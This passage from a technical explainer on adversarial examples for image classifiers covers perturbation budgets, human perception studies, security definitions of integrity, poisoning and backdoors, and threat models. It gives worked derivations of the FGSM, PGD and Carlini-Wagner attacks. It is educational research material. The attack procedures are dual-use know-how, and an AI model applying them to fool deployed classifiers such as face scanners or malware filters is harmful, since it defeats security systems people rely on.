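How much this matters beyond MNIST depends on the budget. A limit of 0.4 is very large, since it lets an attacker raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Budgets for photographs are much tighter. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 16 levels out of 255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class, and that 25 levels can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The only evidence at the common budget of 8 levels is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one unusual defence "not infrequently" also changed what people saw in CIFAR-100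 images. That work did not include a labelling study, so the observation is a reason to check the assumption but not to drop it.

### Noise

Some inputs fool a network without being altered versions of real examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST digits and then fed it 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a confidence above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on these errors was 92.8%. Among the errors, the network labeled nearly half of the images as 5s and none as 8s.

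"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the term "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would say belong to none of the training classes. These inputs aren't altered versions of an original, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions don't apply. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues has a "garbage" class for inputs that people can't label, but a digit classifier with ten outputs has no such class, so any label it gives is wrong. Its fault is being confident in one digit when it could have given each digit a probability of about 10%.

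Some networks avoid this fault. An RBF network, which is confident only near particular stored patterns, made no errors on the noise. A maxout network also made no errors after training on such noise, and it lost no accuracy on digits. But noise altered using the input gradient still fooled it.

Salvatore and colleagues have since measured how varied these images are. Many times over, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class. They estimate that the resulting images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary along about 10.

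The networks may be picking up something in these images that people can see too. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, each with two possible labels. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, about nine in ten agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

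Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found little agreement. People had matched the network's label on only about 10% of the 48-label trials, where chance is 2%, and none of 335 participants agreed with AlexNet on most of the images. In a new experiment, the wrong options shared the picture's colour or shape, so that a glowing orange curve could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement fell close to chance (28.5%, against 25%). People were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features, and the patterns do not depict the objects in any sense that would make the network right.

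### Ordinary mistakes and conspicuous patches

An unaltered photograph that a network mislabels counts as an error under both the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, with a perturbation of size zero. It isn't an adversarial example in the everyday sense, but it does affect robustness statistics, because a network labels an image robustly only if it is right for every permitted perturbation, including none. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet network that labels 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255. More than half of the 37.7% it fails on under attack are images it also mislabels unaltered (20.3% of the total), and the attack causes the other 17.4 percentage points.

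Patches are the reverse case, since the tampering is obvious. Zhou and Firestone describe an attack that alters about 2% of an image's pixels, near the border, and makes a network label a daisy "jaguar". Individual pixels may change by almost the full range from black to white, so the change exceeds any small L∞ budget. The image still shows a daisy, however, and the network is wrong by all three definitions.

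*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. An adversarial example only has to be an input designed to cause a mistake. The 2013 pictures were surprising because the changes to them were invisible, but an attacker may not need invisibility. Some adversarial patches raise a separate difficulty because they look like miniature versions of the target class. If a patch on a photograph of a daisy shows a recognisable jaguar, "jaguar" is no longer clearly wrong, and part of the problem is that each picture is allowed only one label.

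### Counterfactual explanations

A bank's model turns down a loan, and the applicant asks why. One kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval, such as £4,000 more in yearly income. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives the usual way to find one. Writing y⁺ for the desired outcome and d for a distance, a program solves

minimise loss(x′, y⁺) + λ d(x, x′)

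Szegedy and colleagues minimised the same function, written with different symbols, to make a network classify photographs as ostriches. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and bounded the distance between their solutions when they are not. According to *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the implementations provide no precise way to distinguish the two.

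The formula alone cannot account for the difference, which *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) attributes to how the altered input relates to the true label and how strictly it must stay close to the original. The loan example shows why the true label matters. An applicant who really earns £4,000 more may be a better risk, in which case approval is correct and the explanation is useful. If the model would also have approved the same application had it arrived two minutes earlier, an applicant who submits it then is no more creditworthy and has found an exploit. The error-region definition distinguishes these two cases, but the prediction-change definition does not.

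Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that what matters is whether the change means anything to a person. A change in income does, but the same search on a deep image network readily returns a scatter of slightly brighter pixels, which does not. Some newer methods therefore restrict the search. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for instance, searches only images that a generative network can produce and measures distance in a way meant to follow human perception.

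### Whose answer is right

For spam and malware, the correct label is a matter of fact. A file, for example, either attacks the computer or it doesn't. The correct label for a photograph is harder to define. Elsayed and colleagues reject defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, nobody would want the answer that a hurried person gives. The definition would also make it impossible to create an adversarial example for people. But an altered photograph no longer depicts any real scene, so there may be no fact about what object it shows. Elsayed and colleagues settle for the label that people gave the clean image, and assume that their perturbations are too small to change it.

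They then tested whether the perturbations affect people. They designed each one to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is visible. In a laboratory, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation turned upside down, which is just as strong but no longer lines up with the image.

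Most people made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition neither option was correct. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups, which damage to the picture alone would not explain.

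Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the first effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation (95% confidence interval). Their participant numbers match those of the 2018 study and several authors are the same, so this is probably a fuller analysis of the same data rather than a replication. They concede that part of the effect may come from perturbations hiding useful detail. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still erred on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

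Their later experiments are more convincing. Nearly 400 people in each saw two copies of a photograph side by side, with no time limit and perturbation budgets of only 2 to 16 levels. In one version, people might see two copies of an omelette picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. Averaged over the budgets, people chose the copy that the networks' outputs predicted about 56% of the time. At 2 levels, they did so on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

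The perturbations sway people reliably but very weakly. The same participants rarely misnamed a single perturbed picture, even at 16 levels. The assumption behind the norm budget therefore holds well for perturbations computed from ordinary networks.

It holds up much less well for perturbations computed from networks that have had adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples made against the network's current version. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, while those from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of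 the time, compared with 11% by chance.

An L2 size of 30 is large for this research. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels it equals a change of about 20 levels in every value, and it is twelve times the average for the ostrich pictures. But random noise of that size does not change people's answers, and Gaziv and colleagues set out to re-examine the prevailing assumption that no other perturbation of that size would either. These perturbations may have fooled the viewers, or they may have changed what the picture shows. If human labels define the correct class, most of these images have changed class, and a network that kept the old label would be making an invariance error. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference, though Gaziv and colleagues did not test people with unlimited time.

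Such results suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. To test how far this goes, Reznik and colleagues used a generative network to create 1,008 images that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

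The near-chance average is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks disagree on every image, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all the networks cannot be far from 50%. A single network could still have done much better than the others, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the networks that best withstood norm-bounded attacks were not significantly closer to human judgement than the rest.

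## What integrity of a model's output means

Whether an adversarial example is a security problem depends on what the system is for and who gains from the error. Security researchers call the property at stake integrity, a word that had a different meaning before machine learning researchers adopted it.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

US law defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, as quoted in the *information security* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. Someone who copies a hospital's records breaches confidentiality, someone who changes a blood type in them breaches integrity, and someone who shuts down the server breaches availability.

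An adversarial example does not violate integrity under this definition. The attacker made the image and was entitled to send it, and it arrived unchanged. Nobody altered the weights, and the system recorded the label that the network computed. NIST's *integrity* entry collects more than twenty definitions, nearly all of them about unauthorised changes to data. One exception, for navigation and timing services, defines integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes warning them in time when they should not use it. NIST's *system integrity* entry falls between the two, since it requires a system to perform its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. A fooled classifier fails the first requirement but arguably meets the second, because the attacker manipulated only the input.

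Researchers in machine-learning security have shifted the meaning of "integrity" towards correctness. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, equates the two and points out that it is odd to expect correct predictions "on inputs whose integrity was itself not vouched for". Correctness alone is too broad a definition, because every classifier makes ordinary mistakes and nobody treats each one as a security breach.

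### From false negatives to control of outputs

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks, using the example of a system that labels each network event "normal" or "intrusion". An integrity attack gets intrusions labelled "normal". An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. For instance, the system might reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off.

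Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, defined integrity and availability in terms of a classifier's job as a gatekeeper. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the classifier protects, so letting hostile input through violates integrity. The availability goal is to let normal work continue, so blocking harmless input violates availability. For example, an unscrupulous merchant might want a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

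This version applies easily to spam, malware and network intrusions. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, also apply it to biometric login, where an integrity violation gives the attacker access to the service that the classifier protects. This version does not cover the pig that a network labelled "airliner", because neither class is malicious and the network protects nothing. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to two classes, harmful and benign, and left the extension to more classes for future work.

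In 2016, Papernot and colleagues stopped treating the model as a gate and defined an attack on integrity as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In their view, control over the outputs undermines the integrity of the inference process. Their definition covers an attack that makes a car's vision system misread a traffic sign so that the car accelerates. It also covers an attack that only lowers the model's confidence, since an intrusion detector may raise the alarm only above some threshold. False positives count too. A face recognition system that wrongly matches a stranger to an authorised user lets the stranger in, so the dangerous error for a login system is the false positive, while for an intrusion detector it is the false negative.

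The wider definition makes integrity harder to separate from availability. Papernot and colleagues describe camera inputs that force a self-driving car to stop immediately, which blocks the highway. The attacker has chosen the car's behaviour and also prevented others from using the road. "Control" is also a strong word for some attacks, since an attacker who can cause an error without choosing which one has damaged the output but hardly controls it.

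NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) defines an integrity violation as an AI system "being forced to misperform against its intended objectives" and producing outputs that align with the attacker's objective. The first condition excludes people who get the output they want from a system that is working properly, such as someone who uploads a photograph of a cat to get the label "cat". (Papernot and colleagues exclude this case elsewhere by specifying incorrect outputs.) The second condition excludes ordinary mistakes, in keeping with the report's decision to leave plain inaccuracy outside its subject. If an attacker wants only to cause some error, any error they cause meets both conditions.

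The 2025 definition sets no limit on the size of the change, so a conspicuous patch qualifies. Whether a change violates integrity also depends on who set the "intended objectives". A protester who paints their face to defeat a surveillance camera violates the system's integrity just as a burglar would, whatever their reasons. The definition concerns a system with a purpose, so a picture can be an adversarial example without violating integrity. For example, the pig in the lecture slides fooled a network, but nobody was relying on the label.

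### Other ways to get a wrong answer

Adversarial examples are one of several ways to violate integrity, and some failures that resemble them are not integrity violations at all.

| Case | What changes | Weights as honest training left them? | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | the input, at inference | yes | integrity |
| Data poisoning | the training data | no | integrity or availability |
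| Backdoor | the training data or code, and later the input | no | integrity |
| Tampering with weights or hardware | the finished model, or the machine running it | no, or the machine miscalculates | integrity or availability |
| Denial of service | the load on the system | yes | availability |
| Distribution shift | the world, with no attacker involved | yes | none |

Barreno and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a spammer who plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur treats both messages the same. If its owner trains it on the harmless one, it learns to let the spam through.

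A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example because the attacker alters an input at inference in both cases. But a backdoor relies on a weakness the attacker planted. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker poisons the training data so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that arises without any such tampering, and Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they tried.

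Editing a model's stored weights or interfering with a chip changes the computation itself, and conventional security has tools to detect this. Comparing the weights' checksum with a known value reveals an edit, and repeating the calculation on a second machine can reveal a faulty chip. Neither check detects an adversarial example, because the unaltered model gives the same wrong answer to it on every machine.

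Some denial-of-service attacks use specially made inputs. An energy-latency attack sends a model inputs that take an unusual amount of time and electricity to process. As in many adversarial attacks, the attacker needs only the ability to send queries, but the model's answers may still be correct.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that inputs will resemble the training data, but it does so without an attacker, as when snow falls or a hospital buys a new scanner. An attacker breaks the same assumption on purpose, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. An engineer can collect snowy pictures, count the errors and expect a similar rate next winter. But a measured error rate is a less reliable prediction when there is an attacker, who studies the classifier, picks inputs on which it fails and picks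 new ones after it is repaired.

Image spam followed this pattern. In 2006 spammers began putting text into images, where filters could not read it. Filter designers added software to extract the text, spammers added noise to confuse it, and researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Biggio and colleagues say the cause is debatable. The new filters may have helped, but images also required more of spammers' time and bandwidth than text.

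### A correct computation of a wrong answer

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot tell which model produced the reply, and the provider might have substituted a cheaper one. Under verifiable inference, the server attaches evidence that the output is what the agreed model computes from the given input. *Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence: trusted hardware, having others repeat the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof. Only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check the result at any later time, without the weights and relying on cryptographic assumptions alone.

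This field has its own definition of integrity, which *NanoZK* (2026) states formally. The provider publishes a commitment c, a short string that ties it to one particular set of weights W. For an input x it then returns an output y and a proof π. Writing f for the function that the network with weights W computes, the requirement is:

if y ≠ f(x), then Pr[the verifier accepts π for x, y and c] ≤ negl(λ)

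Here λ is a security parameter, comparable to key length, and negl(λ) shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. A provider with any feasible amount of computing power therefore has practically no chance of passing off another model's output as f(x).

Suppose someone sends such a system the pig with the computed noise. The network computes "airliner", the server proves that this is the network's output, and the verifier accepts the proof. If the server returned "pig" instead, the verifier would reject the answer, because the committed network doesn't compute "pig" from that picture. The proof establishes that y = f(x), but the user wants to know whether f(x) is the true label. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate symbol, g, for the true mapping from inputs to labels, which a trained model only approximates and which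 the proof doesn't involve.

The two problems also involve different attackers. *NanoZK* assumes a dishonest provider that might swap the model or fabricate an output, whereas an adversarial example comes from whoever supplies the input, and the provider may be honest.

The output "airliner" would therefore still pass verification even if proofs were free and instant. In practice they are slow. According to *zkComposer* (2026), a system called zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove the generation of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a 192-core machine. Generating them took 0.095 seconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

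Cryptography can help if the proof concerns a different statement. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove, without revealing the network's weights, that no perturbation of a given input within a stated L∞ budget changes the network's label. Their system can prove such a certificate for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters in about five minutes, and checking the proof takes ten seconds.

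Someone who receives a suspicious image could try to certify it. If they succeed, the image cannot be an altered version, within the budget, of any image that the network labels differently. Like the prediction-change definition, the certificate only compares the network's outputs with each other, so an image can be certified even if the network is wrong about its whole neighbourhood.

### The picture that changes when the system shrinks it

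Networks usually take images of a fixed size, so the surrounding software shrinks larger ones first. Suppose a system reduces pictures of 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 10 × 10. An attacker who knows which pixels the system keeps can take a photograph of a pig and overwrite just those pixels with a small picture of an airliner. At full size, 99% of the photograph is unchanged, and a person sees a pig with a fine speckle at most. The network receives a clean picture of an airliner and labels it "airliner".

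A person uploaded what anyone would call a picture of a pig, and the system answered "airliner". The network made no mistake, because the small picture at its input really does show an airliner, and a flawless classifier would give the same answer. The image therefore meets the definition of an adversarial example at the point of upload, where someone has altered it on purpose, the right answer is still "pig" and the output is wrong, but not at the network's input, where "airliner" is correct.

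Papernot and colleagues provide terms that resolve this. They describe a pipeline in which a system collects an input, processes it digitally, passes it to the model and acts on the output. An attacker can target the input to the pipeline or the input to the model, and integrity applies to both the model and the whole system. In the resizing case, the pipeline failed and the system lost its integrity, but the model did not. NIST's definition supports the same conclusion because it concerns an AI system that misperforms.

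This also determines which fixes would work. Training the network on adversarial examples would not help, but resizing by averaging each block would, because each planted pixel would then contribute only 1% of the result and the airliner would almost disappear. Where a person reviews the images, showing them the small version would expose the trick. A proof of inference would not expose it, even if the proof covered the resizing, because the software resized the image exactly as its designers intended.

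### Describing the attacker

A claim that a system resists attack means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one chosen output (a targeted attack). ImageNet has many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making a network mistake one terrier for another, which may be useless. A targeted attack must produce one particular label out of the 999 wrong ones. Older papers use "targeted" differently. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack on a particular input, such as the one spam message the attacker needs to deliver.

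Attackers' knowledge of a model is usually described as ranging from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defences. A black-box attacker knows at most the model's answers to queries, which may be a score for every class or only the label, depending on the system. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

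They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box tests as a way to find out what the worst attacker could do. Papernot adds two reasons not to rely on keeping the model secret. An insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Even if the model stays secret, an attacker who can send it queries can train a substitute on its answers and attack that, as in the experiment on PDF files.

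Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and by how much. The norm budget is one limit, but many real limits don't involve norms. Altered malware must still run, and some features of a file cannot change independently of one another. Barreno and colleagues mention that an attacker may control every packet sent over a network, but the routers along the way change the packets' timing and order. Papernot and colleagues distinguish attackers who can set the model's input values directly from those who must go through the pipeline, for instance by holding a printed picture in front of a camera. A full threat model might specify an attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit, has never seen the car's software and can only put stickers on the sign.

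### The argument against trusting the output

The case that adversarial examples undermine deployed models has five premises:

1. Near almost every input that a network handles correctly lies one that it gets wrong.
2. A realistic attacker can find it.
3. No known defence removes the problem and leaves the network usefully accurate.
4. The altered input still works after passing through everything between the attacker and the network.
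5. The system acts on the output, and the attack is worth the attacker's effort.

Therefore nobody can trust the output when an interested party controls the input.

The conclusion is that a label is poor evidence when the person who supplied the input had something to gain from that label, even if most outputs are correct. The claim that attackers control the output requires stronger versions of the first two premises, because the nearby input must produce the label the attacker chose, not just any wrong label.

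The results from 2013 are the first support for the premise that almost any input can be changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. The premise would be false if, for most inputs, no change small enough to preserve the true label produced a wrong answer. A proof of this would refute the premise, as would evidence that the altered inputs had really changed class. A few robust images would not be enough, nor would a failed search for wrong answers, since a better search might succeed.

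Even if the wrong answers exist, attackers may be unable to find them. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function turns files of any length into a short string, so some files must share a string, but the function is secure as long as nobody can find two that do. The second premise would fail in a similar way if finding the wrong answers required weights or scores that real attackers cannot get, or more queries than they can make.

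A single good defence would refute the third premise if it withstood adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence. Rejecting suspicious inputs would count as a defence if the system did not also reject too many legitimate ones. How much accuracy is "useful" depends on the job, and a malware filter that blocks one legitimate file in ten is probably useless. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which hold however much computing power an attacker has. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so a later attack may still break them.

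The fourth premise is that the attacker can get an altered input to the system with the perturbation intact. It would fail if compression, lighting, camera angle or resizing reliably destroyed the perturbation, or if the attacker had no way to give the system an altered input.

The last premise is about both the system and the attacker. It fails if a person or an independent sensor checks the output before it has any effect. It also fails if an easier attack works just as well, since few burglars will compute a perturbation to fool a face scanner when a stolen key opens the same door. Papernot makes a similar point about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Making them harder for machines achieves little when attackers can cheaply pay people to solve them.

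A defence can also leave adversarial examples in place but make finding them take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. If one of the premises were false, the argument would fail, but its conclusion could still be true of a particular system. In the example of the resized pig, the system gives a wrong answer even though its network makes no mistakes.

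## How an attacker finds the perturbation

Whether the argument's second premise holds, that a realistic attacker can find the wrong answers, depends mostly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the input gradient and follow it, while one who can only send pictures to a web service has to estimate the gradient from the answers or use another network's gradient. The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed the weights and repeated a long minimisation several times for each picture. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single gradient is often enough.

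### One step along the gradient

Their method treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the entries of the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. In one line,

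δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. (Goodfellow and colleagues write J for the loss, so the formula often appears with ∇ₓJ.) Even values with a very slight slope move by the full ε, because changing more values does not increase the L∞ size. To aim for a chosen label t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for t and steps the other way, with δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

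A classifier with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Its weights are (2, −3, 1), it has no added constant, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) the score is

2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, turns this into a probability of 0.62 for "positive", which is the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −0.38 times the weights, or (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), and its signs are (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore changes the input to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, the probability falls to 0.475, and the label flips. The score drops by 0.6, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 2 + 3 + 1.

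A smaller change would have been enough. To lower the score by 0.5, each feature has to move by 0.5/6, or about 0.083, and anything beyond that flips the label. This is the smallest sufficient change in the L∞ norm. In the L2 norm, the most efficient direction is opposite to the weight vector, where each unit of distance lowers the score by √(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 3.74. The smallest L2 change is therefore 0.5/3.74, or about 0.134, and the perturbation is (−0.071, 0.107, −0.036). The best attack depends on the norm, since this perturbation changes the second feature by more than 0.083, while the smallest L∞ perturbation has an L2 size of 0.144.

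FGSM is exact here because a linear score has the same slopes everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on the same kind of linear model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The attack raised the error rate to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The method also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts the field's best-known example, a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labels correctly. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon". On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

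A budget of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so these digits looked dirty. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this budget was acceptable because nearly every MNIST pixel means either "ink" or "no ink", and people could still read the digits easily. The panda image is better evidence about changes nobody can see, but it is only one example.

### Many small steps

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, so a single long step can overshoot. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255. A single FGSM step fooled it on 49.2% of pictures, while ten steps, each a tenth as long and using a new gradient, fooled it on 99.6%.

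The standard version of this idea is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
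4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from black to white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the formula

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π stands for the pulling back, called projection. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

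For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2. A value that starts at level 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the slope is positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which projection reduces to 108. If the slope later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value comes back down, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

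More steps and more starting points make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues measured this with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on an adversarially trained MNIST network that labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Attack | Starting points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

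The network was the same throughout, so testing it only with FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors that the strongest attack found.

To test whether more searching would help, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. Attack settings still vary between studies. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used three starting points and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, on small images of clothing, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

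### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

PGD spends a fixed budget to do as much damage as it can. Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 problem of finding the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label t. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term keeps the perturbation small. (In the L2 version it is the squared norm.) The second measures how far the network is from answering t:

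f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, so the inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit for t. Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and the attacker wants "dog". The cat logit is 3 higher than the dog logit, so f is 3. As the attack alters the picture, the difference shrinks, and it turns negative once the dog logit exceeds the cat logit.

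The number κ sets how far dog must lead before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as dog ties for the highest score, and the search goes back to shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until dog leads by 5, which produces a larger perturbation and a more confident wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to fool a second network that they had not used in the attack.

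The constant c balances the two terms, as in the 2013 search, but here it weights the label instead of the size of the change. If c is too large, the first steps move towards the label regardless of how much they alter the picture, so Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. In their comparison of different versions, they allowed 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps per attack, compared with one for FGSM.

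An attacker can use a change of variables to satisfy the box constraint, which requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1. The attacker writes the perturbed image x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps the values in range because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Stored images need whole grey levels, so the attacker then rounds the result and, where rounding spoils the attack, repairs it by changing one value at a time.

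Using logits instead of the cross-entropy loss made a large difference. When a network is very sure of its answer, the softmax output barely responds to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the slope of a cross-entropy objective was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both points. One value does work throughout with logits, because they change almost linearly between the two.

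On MNIST, the attack produced the chosen label every time, even when Carlini and Wagner chose the wrong label that was hardest to reach for each digit. They also made Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the same one-level change as in the panda picture.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which presented the attack, also describes a faster related attack called DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the picture, computes the smallest L2 step to the boundary as in the three-feature example, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. It does not aim for a particular label.

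### A standard set of attacks

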